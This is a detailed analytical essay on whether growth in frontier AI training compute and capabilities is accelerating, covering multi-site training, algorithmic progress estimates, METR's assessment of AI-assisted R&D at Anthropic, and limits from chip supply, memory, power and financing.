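The nine-month rise that ended with GPT-3 is the best candidate for an acceleration, but it looks like a catch-up after a pause of nearly three years. From GNMT in September 2016 to GPT-3, the record grew only 2.9x a year, more slowly than the long-run trend. After GPT-3, growth continued at about 5x a year, far below the rate of those nine months. The Transformer sped up growth among language models, but mostly while they were catching up with the largest models of other kinds.

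The evidence better fits the view that these methods removed limits. *Megatron-LM* made it practical to train models too large for one GPU, and the combined approach of 2021 did the same for models too large for one server. Demand also drove the methods, since engineers had little reason to solve these problems until developers wanted larger models.

Removing limits can still have a very large effect. If the number of chips per run had stopped growing in 2018 and nothing else had changed, compute would have grown about 2.5x a year instead of 4.17x. After seven years, the largest runs would have been about 40 times smaller. This estimate exaggerates the effect of any single method, because engineers would have looked for alternatives. Some kinds of training, such as AlphaGo Zero's independent games, also needed little of this engineering.

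Training runs may be close to new limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that with H100 chips and the methods of 2024, a three-month run would start to lose efficiency above about 10^28 FLOP, because the chips would spend too long moving data. The largest known run used one-twentieth of that, but growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 would reach 10^28 FLOP in early 2027. The limit is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. In their formula, doubling either the batch size or the length of the run raises the limit fourfold, and faster connections between servers could raise it to about 10^30 FLOP.

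### Training across several data centres

A developer that outgrows its largest site could spread a training run over several. So far, single sites have grown almost fast enough to make this unnecessary. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. If training runs also get 1.4x longer each year, the compute used in a single-site run could grow 4.6x a year. But according to *CrossPipe* (2025), several smaller facilities can be more practical than one enormous one, and customers of cloud providers often can't get enough GPUs in a single region.

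The main obstacle is the network. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers it prohibitive to synchronise data centres after every batch. In the earlier example, chips computed for four seconds and then exchanged 40 gigabytes. If the connection between sites carried one gigabyte a second, the exchange would take 40 seconds, and the chips would be idle 91% of the time.

One solution is to synchronise less often. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Synchronising every 100 steps would cut the idle time in the example to 9%. However, the copies diverge between synchronisations, which can make the combined model worse.

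Researchers have since tried to reduce the waiting further. *NoLoCo* (2025) removes the step in which all copies synchronise at once. In tests on models with up to 6.8 billion parameters, it trained up to four times faster than DiLoCo and reached slightly better results. *DiLoCoX* (2025) is designed for training models with more than 100 billion parameters on slow networks, and *Agora* is designed for training over the internet on computers that anyone can contribute.

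*CrossPipe* also considers putting different layers in different data centres, so that the sites exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. This can greatly reduce communication for very large models. For a trillion-parameter model with layers 25,000 units wide and batches of 4 million tokens, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas imply that two sites exchange 2 × 10^11 numbers per step if each holds half the layers, compared with 2 × 10^12 if each holds a full copy. The delay between sites can still leave chips idle, so *CrossPipe* looks for schedules that keep them busy.

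The models in these experiments are much smaller than frontier models. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 6.8-billion-parameter model takes about 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 90,000 times less than Grok 4. Even a 100-billion-parameter model would take 400 times less than Grok 4.

If these methods work at the frontier, linking sites would cause a one-off jump in the size of the largest possible run. Epoch AI's estimates for mid-2026 are about 740,000 H100-equivalents at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and 450,000 at its sister site in Wisconsin. OpenAI uses both. Together they would provide 1.6 times the computing power of Atlanta alone, a gain equal to three or four months of growth at 5x a year. Developers would have to keep linking more sites to make the trend steeper.

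## Algorithmic progress and faster capability growth

Spreading a training run over more chips lets a developer use more compute. Other improvements, such as better training data, a better balance of parameters and tokens, or a different network design, let a developer get the same result with less compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a benchmark score took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and 10^24 FLOP in 2025, the requirement fell ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

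Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If training compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 15x. After two years, the largest run would use 25 times as many operations but perform like a run 225 times as large that used the old methods.

Faster capability growth is weak evidence that growth in training compute has sped up, because better methods can make models improve faster even if training runs stay the same size.

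### Estimating the rate

Developers rarely train two models to exactly the same score in different years, so researchers have to fit a curve through many models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and added time to the Chinchilla formula for prediction error:

L = L₀ + a / (N × e^(gt))^α + b / (D × e^(ht))^β

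N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the model's publication date in years. The rates g and h measure how quickly better methods reduce the parameters and data needed. Each year, a developer can reach the same error with e^g times fewer parameters and e^h times fewer tokens, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(g+h).

Ho and colleagues found that this requirement had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8x reduction a year, usually rounded to 3x. They also found that growth in training compute had improved performance more over the period than better methods had.

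The effects of model size and better methods are hard to separate because models grew while methods improved. If every developer had followed the 5x trend exactly, later models would always have been larger, and no fit could have shown how much of their improvement came from size. The useful evidence comes from models off the trend, such as small models trained late, and few of these have reliable compute figures.

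Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Epoch AI estimated about 6x a year using capability scores that combine many benchmarks, with a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated 16x to 60x a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute needed per year | Effective compute growth if training compute grows 5x |
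|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8x (1.8–5.3x) | 14x (9–26x) |
| Epoch AI | Scores across many benchmarks | 6x (1–50x) | 30x (5–250x) |
| MIRI's team | Matching a capability that already exists | 16–60x | – |

The last cell is empty because MIRI's team instead measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. If the first model at some level took 10^26 FLOP, a rate of 16x to 60x means that a follower a year later would need only 1.7 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Unlike the first developer, followers know that the level is reachable, can read about some of the methods, and can train on text generated by the first model. In that last case, part of the reduction arises only because the follower's total leaves out the compute used to train the first model. These advantages don't help a developer who is trying to build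 the most capable model, so multiplying 16x or 60x by the growth of the largest runs would greatly exaggerate the growth of effective compute at the frontier.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which methods were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same error. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other research that the ones they had not tested added less than another tenfold. The combined gain is under 100-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

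Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. When they extrapolated that pattern to the size of frontier training runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

A small difference between two scaling laws can produce this effect. Suppose the reducible part of the error is proportional to C^(−0.05) with an old method and C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is training compute. To match a run of size C with the new method, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2. The ratio of old to new compute therefore grows with C^0.2, so it is ten times higher for a run 100,000 times larger. If training compute grows 5x a year, this ratio rises about 1.4x a year at the frontier, even if no one develops another method.

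A single yearly rate is therefore misleading. Developers of small models gained less than 100-fold over eleven years, or at most about 1.5x a year. The 6,930-fold gain works out to 2.2x a year, but only developers who could afford frontier runs got it. The usual multiplication of 5x by 3x also treats compute growth and algorithmic progress as independent. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, slower compute growth would also lower measured algorithmic progress, so growth in effective compute would slow more than it would if the two were independent.

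However, they extrapolated their figure for the frontier from very small models, and the Transformer was an unusually large change. Many of the other innovations they tested depended little on scale.

### Whether better algorithms raise or lower training compute

When methods improve, a developer needs less compute to reach a fixed level of capability, but one who wants the best model for the money may use more, because each unit of compute achieves more. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the benefit of additional effective compute diminishes.

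Let A be algorithmic efficiency and C training compute, so that effective compute is A × C. Suppose that the developer's benefit is proportional to (A × C)^s, with s between 0 and 1, and that compute has a fixed price per unit. The developer should keep buying compute until one more unit would bring in no more than it costs. At that point, C is proportional to A^(s/(1−s)), so better algorithms make it worth buying more compute. If the benefit instead grows only with the logarithm of effective compute, which is log A + log C, an efficiency gain adds the same benefit however much compute the developer buys, so it doesn't change how much is worth buying.

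| How the benefit depends on effective compute | Training compute after methods become 3x as efficient |
|---|---|
| Fixed target, no benefit from exceeding it | Falls to a third |
| Logarithm | Unchanged |
| Fourth root (s = 0.25) | 1.4x |
| Square root (s = 0.5) | 3x |

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year since 2020 while algorithms improved, so efficiency gains haven't reduced compute over the long run. It's less clear that they increased it, because cheaper chips, growing revenue and higher spending by competitors could each have raised budgets without better algorithms.

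The effect can be different in the short run, because a developer has only the chips it has already bought or rented. If a new method makes a smaller training run good enough, the developer can use some of those chips for experiments or for serving customers instead, as probably happened with GPT-5. Records of final training runs then leave out the freed compute, although the company is using as much compute as before.

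Faster algorithmic progress would also shorten the best length for a training run. That length came to 8.6 months with algorithms improving 3x a year and price-performance rising 1.35x a year. If algorithms improved 6x a year instead, it would be 1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 6) years, or 5.7 months.

Compute also affects algorithmic progress. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and the benefits of some methods appear only in large tests. A company that doubles its research compute may therefore get faster algorithmic progress without making its final training runs larger.

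### Capability growth since reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single capability score for each model. It combines many benchmarks, because any one benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The index gives each model a capability m and each benchmark a difficulty d, and treats the model's expected score on the benchmark as

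1 / (1 + e^(−k(m − d)))

where k describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the results together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

Epoch AI finds that the index has grown about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year for other models. On a hypothetical benchmark with k = 0.1, a score of 50% would rise in one year to 80% at the faster rate and 65% at the slower rate.

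Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in three. It used the same kind of curve fitting as the 2024 tests on training compute, which had found no firm evidence of a speed-up. Reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in capability and a trend roughly two to three times as steep as before.

New post-training methods are the natural explanation for the faster growth in capability, and the timing fits well. Faster growth in training compute can't be the cause, because the leading models' training runs were growing unusually slowly when capability sped up.

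Some of the gain, however, comes from using more compute after training, which isn't algorithmic progress in the strict sense. Reasoning models use far more compute to answer a question, and letting a model work for longer can raise its score. Training compute doesn't include this additional computation.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the index's scale. A point near the top may not represent the same improvement as a point further down, and researchers write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

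### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2026, there was some evidence of a further acceleration at Anthropic. The most detailed account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. The data covered pre-training, reinforcement learning, training compute, staffing and the scores of unreleased models.

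METR measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and evidence it could not publish, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and they limit the claim to well-specified tasks.

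The estimate relies partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate in the documentation for a Haiku model was about 1.7x, and adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9x.

METR's staff are unusually confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration in capabilities. Compute may still have contributed to progress, since Anthropic's training runs could have kept growing quickly but no faster than before.

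How much would algorithms have to improve to make up the difference? Suppose that AECI rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute, that training compute grows 5x a year throughout, and that methods originally improved 3x a year. Effective compute then grew 15x a year before the acceleration. A pace r times as fast requires growth of 15^r, of which training compute still supplies 5x:

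| Pace of capability growth compared with before | Effective compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 15x | 3x |
| 1.5x | 58x | 12x |
| 1.9x | 172x | 34x |
| 2.8x | 1,960x | 393x |

Doubling the pace of capability growth requires far more than doubling algorithmic progress, because compute growth, which accounted for more than half of capability growth, did not speed up. Algorithmic progress of 34x a year is well above the central estimates for the frontier. Anthropic's methods may now be improving that quickly. More modestly, recent post-training may be especially good at raising scores on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which AECI emphasises. METR lists this emphasis as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

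### How much of it comes from AI

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess, made with considerable uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own models for research. If that means 80% of the extra progress, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

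In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model reported much larger gains, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This can be consistent with a doubling of overall progress, since AI may speed up only some parts of the work. For example, making 55% of the work 12 times as fast would double the overall speed. But people have little basis for judging how long their work would have taken without AI, and METR itself considers the reports hard to interpret.

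AI assistance is also less likely to explain the start of the acceleration than its later stages, because researchers need months to adopt a new model, find improvements and train another model with them. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One of the Anthropic researchers it quotes favours an explanation that is unrelated to AI assistance and that Anthropic redacted.

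### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have answered the question directly. METR's confidence about training compute also depends on figures that readers can't see.

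Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, first author of the 2018 study on batch sizes, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement isn't independent confirmation, though both could be right about the overall pace.

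METR is more independent than a company reporting on itself, though imperfectly so. It accepts no payment from developers, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. That matters because shifting compute towards capabilities experiments could speed up algorithmic progress without changing the growth of training runs.

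The 1.9x estimate is also sensitive to choices that METR did publish. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative analyses gave 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Either way, the 1.9x estimate describes only Anthropic and can't be applied to the whole industry.

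### A one-off jump

A single unusually good model can make a trend look steeper. If Anthropic's growth had stayed at its old rate, a one-time jump worth 0.9 years of ordinary progress would have produced the same total gain over the year. Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump, because its training run may have been several times larger than those of Anthropic's earlier models.

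In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the released models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change of slope. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human help.) He thinks the unreleased models rule out a one-time jump because they continue along the steeper line.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several other trend lines. A jump at Mythos together with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points well. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to allow time for Mythos to affect Anthropic's research, gives 1.69x. By these fits, a jump explains some of the apparent acceleration but leaves a large part of it. They are rough, since dprkay worked from a published chart with few points and wide error bars, but they show how much the estimate depends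 on the shape of the curve.

METR's statement about compute doesn't settle whether training compute jumped. Dprkay first read it as ruling out a jump, then noted that it may mean only that compute was not doubling faster than before. One large run can permanently raise capability without changing the long-run growth rate of compute. Mythos could even have been on the compute trend if later models fell below it.

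### A late arrival

Another objection accepts that the slope changed but questions whether the change was new. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth rate roughly doubled, as OpenAI's had.

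On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later than OpenAI, so the frontier has not doubled its pace twice. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, so it was slightly faster again after both had, and it caught up. This would be a composition effect, like the rapid growth of language models' training compute before 2020.

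METR's lower estimate for all developers fits Nostalgebraist's explanation. If OpenAI was already improving quickly before October 2025, including its models makes the earlier trend steeper and the later acceleration smaller. METR's finding on training compute fits too, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without its total compute growing faster. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its growth changed. The explanation therefore holds only if the scale of the reinforcement learning mattered, not just its introduction.

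Revenue is similarly hard to interpret. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81x in the first three months of 2026. He notes that part of such growth may come from taking customers from competitors, which can't continue once Anthropic has most of the market.

Future models should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, its capability growth should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, growth should keep speeding up as the assistants improve, and OpenAI's should speed up again too. AI assistance also requires compute. Dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that AI use by the company's researchers at the 90th percentile reached about $7,500 a day each in August 2026, twice as much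 as five weeks earlier. If that figure reflects public prices, the real cost is probably much lower, but it could still double only a few more times before becoming hard to sustain.

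## Whether chip supply can sustain the trend

The largest training runs have grown about 5x a year since 2020, while the supply of AI chips has grown that fast only briefly. Runs can outgrow supply by using a larger share of it each year, but only while that share is small. Estimates of how long the trend can last therefore depend on how much of the supply the largest runs already use, and on which supply one measures.

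| What is measured | Growth per year | Period | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | Since 2024 | October 2026 |
| All AI chips delivered so far (the stock) | About 3x | 2025 | May 2026 |
| Chips that OpenAI uses | 4.1x | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | September 2026 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3x | Since August 2024 | June 2026 |
| Largest training runs (top-5 language models) | 5x | Since 2020 | November 2026 |

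All five estimates come from Epoch AI. It counts chips as sold once they are ready for installation, which can be months before they go online. It converts them to H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and warns that real performance can differ.

### Sales and stock

In 2023, sales of computing power grew about 6x, according to Epoch AI. Most of that surge came from one product. In the last quarter of 2022, buyers received about 91,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia and Google chips, and a year later about 534,000, by the figures in Epoch AI's sales table. The H100 and its close relative, the H200, made up nearly nine-tenths of the increase. (The 2022 figure leaves out one month of Google's chips.)

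Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant. It could also be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Google's TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter, which suggests that growth may pick up again.

The stock grew faster than sales in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents, while the capacity added that year was 2.7 times what was added in 2024. This happens whenever sales have recently slowed from a faster pace, because the older stock is small compared with current sales. Suppose that a new market sells one unit in its first year and six in its second, then grows 2.5x a year:

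| Year | New chips | Growth in new chips | Stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6x | 7 | 7x |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5x | 22 | 3.1x |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5x | 59.5 | 2.7x |
| 5 | 93.8 | 2.5x | 153.3 | 2.6x |

The chip stock's growth rate falls towards that of chip sales within a few years. The real market seems to be at about year 4. Buyers added roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so if sales grew 2.5x in 2026, they would add 33 million and make the stock 2.7 times as large. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6x over the past year.

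Even if sales had stopped growing after 2025, the stock would still have grown 1.7x in 2026 and 1.4x in 2027.

### How long runs can outgrow supply

If the compute used by the largest training run grows 5x a year and chip supply grows 2.5x a year, the largest run's share of supply doubles every year. Starting from 1% of the world's available chip time, the largest run would use 2% after one year, 64% after six years and all of it after about 6.6 years.

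The world's stock of AI chips averaged about 12 million H100-equivalents in 2025, enough to supply about 1.05 × 10^11 H100-hours a year. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, or roughly 0.23% of that supply. If that share doubled every year, a single training run would use the entire supply in early 2034.

No developer can use all the world's chips, however, so the trend would run into trouble much sooner:

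| Chips available for one run | Share of a year's chip time | Years after Grok 4 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the chips of a developer with 10% of the stock, for three months | 1.25% | 2.4 |
| Half the chips of a developer with 20% of the stock, for six months | 5% | 4.4 |
| Every chip in the world, for a year | 100% | 8.7 |

A developer with a tenth of the world's chips would reach its limit around the end of 2027. Even that assumes it diverts half its chips from experiments and customers to a three-month training run, which Josh You thought would have been irresponsible for OpenAI in 2025. Longer runs would help only up to their best length, roughly six to nine months. After that, the trend could continue only if leading developers acquired a larger share of the world's chips.

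### Who uses the chips

The leading developers still have room to do that. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 how much computing capacity each of them used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
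| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The shares are based on the 16 million chips that were online if installation takes one quarter, not the 20 million sold. On that assumption, the five developers used 38% of the world's working AI chips. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were online and the developers' share was about half.

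Five large cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they rent much of it out or use it for things other than training AI models. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta was using about half of its own chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users.

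OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the working stock. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with a combined 20% and grow 4x a year while the stock grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, they can grow hardly any faster than the stock.

They may not be outgrowing the industry as clearly as the illustration suggests. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5x in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also includes an estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending. It is similar for the end of 2025 but higher for 2024, which puts growth at only 3.2x, barely faster than growth in the stock of AI chips. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they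 require fewer assumptions.

The estimates for Anthropic imply that its computing capacity grew 5.7x in 2025, but Epoch AI based the 2024 figure on spending and the 2025 figure on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending grew 2.7x that year. Capacity would grow faster than spending if computing got cheaper, but probably not by 5.7x unless much of the new capacity arrived late in the year.

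Evidence from 2026 points to faster growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, about three times as much as in 2025. GPU rental prices rose about 30%, and Epoch AI considers the two companies the most likely cause. The increase also suggests that supply was already falling short of demand.

### Packaging, memory and logic

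An AI chip needs three scarce inputs. Logic dies do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds them data, and advanced packaging joins the two with very short, dense connections. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the logic dies and does most of the packaging.

Packaging was the tightest limit on chip supply in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four leading US designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. The bottleneck eased as TSMC expanded. Estimates that Epoch AI collected put TSMC's capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints, capacity grew 2.6x in 2024 and 1.9x in 2025. It still grew more slowly than the computing power of new chips, so each wafer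 had to carry more computing power.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main limit on chip supply in 2025. Newer chips need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200. For a while, US designers could take over supply that had gone to China. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, shortly before new US export controls closed off that market. That supply could be redirected only once, and by the second half of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all of the world's HBM.

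The three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have since sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' component spending between early 2024 and late 2025.

Logic dies left more room for growth. The four designers used about 12% of the most advanced production in 2025, sharing the factories with makers of phones, computers and networking equipment. AI companies could outbid those makers for wafers without waiting for new factories. If AI demand for wafers doubled every year and total capacity stayed the same, AI would need all of that capacity in about three years. Capacity is growing, but Rubin and other new chips are moving to a newer manufacturing process, where AI will take a larger share from the start.

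Epoch AI measured 2.5x growth during these shortages, but they make a return to 6x unlikely. In 2023, the industry could multiply its purchases from a small base, but by 2025 it was already using nearly all the available packaging and memory.

### Data centres and power

Developers also have to put the chips somewhere, preferably close together. The record for a single site has kept to its trend so far, but the planned sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 list suggest a pause. In the last column, the trend line starts at Epoch AI's fitted value for August 2024 and doubles every seven months:

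| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 470,000 | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 780,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million | 1.3 million |
| October 2027, planned | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | 3.9 million |
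| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 5.2 million |

If Colossus 2 doesn't expand, the record will stay at 1.5 million for almost a year, and Goodnight will then reach only about half the trend level. Hyperion would bring the record back to within three or four months of the trend. For training runs to keep growing through most of 2027, developers would have to train for longer at a single site or link several sites.

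A new project started now would finish too late to fill the gap, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. If the record keeps growing 3.3x a year, it will grow 12-fold in that time, so whoever is to hold it in late 2028 must already be building a site twelve times as large as today's largest. However, Epoch AI's database covers only 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI data centers*, and owners can expand existing sites more quickly.

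Power use is growing more slowly than computing power. The record for one site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year, while computing power grows 3.3x a year. Each watt therefore provides roughly 1.4x as much computing as it did a year earlier. Power use by the leading AI supercomputers had previously doubled every year, and Epoch AI calculated that at that pace the largest would need 9 gigawatts in 2030.

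Powering all the world's AI chips is a greater challenge. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips sold by early 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts. A data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips, which brings the total to roughly 20 gigawatts. If total computing power grows 2.5x a year and computing power per watt grows 1.4x a year, electricity use grows about 1.8x a year. At that rate, it would rise from 20 gigawatts to nearly 200 within four years, enough for roughly 150 million American homes.

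Limited power hasn't yet slowed the growth of the largest sites, but it already affects where developers build. For one expansion, Anthropic will use five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts each, partly because land that already has a large power connection and permits is scarce, according to Epoch AI. Using several sites is a sensible way to add capacity for customers and experiments, but it makes a single very large training run harder.

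### Money

Spending and cheaper computing together account for the growth in supply. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is growing 1.7x a year, and price-performance 1.49x. Their product is 2.5x, the same as the measured growth in new capacity. The match is partly luck, since the companies also spend on buildings and on equipment unrelated to AI. Still, the product gives a rough idea of what different budgets would buy:

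| Growth in spending per year | Growth in new capacity per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5x |
| 1.4x | 2.1x |
| 1.7x | 2.5x |
| 2.7x | 4x |
| 3.4x | 5x |

The present rate will be hard to maintain. The five companies' operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment, is growing only 1.23x a year. Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed it around the third quarter of 2026. On those trends, Oracle's spending had already exceeded its cash flow, Amazon's was about to, and Microsoft's would not until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's cash flow after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year.

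A company that crosses that point can continue by borrowing or selling shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and that Amazon has sold bonds. All five companies are still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over many years.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cites Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion expansion in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly all of the $50 billion as debt. About $34.5 billion will pay for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which a separate company will buy and lease to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of that debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the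 guaranteed part but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which has no guarantee and would be repaid after the rest if Anthropic defaults.

This is good evidence that a fast-growing developer can spend far more than it earns, but weaker evidence about the industry's total spending, which is more than ten times as large. Most of the lenders also relied on a promise to pay from the supplier, Broadcom, which can't guarantee unlimited amounts. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance over 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would cost nearly $700 billion at the same price per gigawatt.

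Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then close to that level until 2030. Growth in new capacity would fall to about 2.1x in 2027 and 1.5x afterwards. A lasting fall is the most likely way for supply to slow the growth of training compute, although the effect would take some years because the total stock of chips would keep growing. The forecast deserves some scepticism, since analysts raised their estimate for 2026 by half between January and July.

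If supply grew 5x a year, it would no longer be a limit, but spending would have to grow 3.4x a year. Spending would rise from $1.1 trillion in 2027 to almost $13 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of the world's economic output. Epoch AI thinks even 4x growth would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

### Growth without more chips

Even if chip supply doesn't change, a developer can make a one-time increase in the size of its final training runs by reassigning chips from experiments or from serving customers. Serving customers used about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

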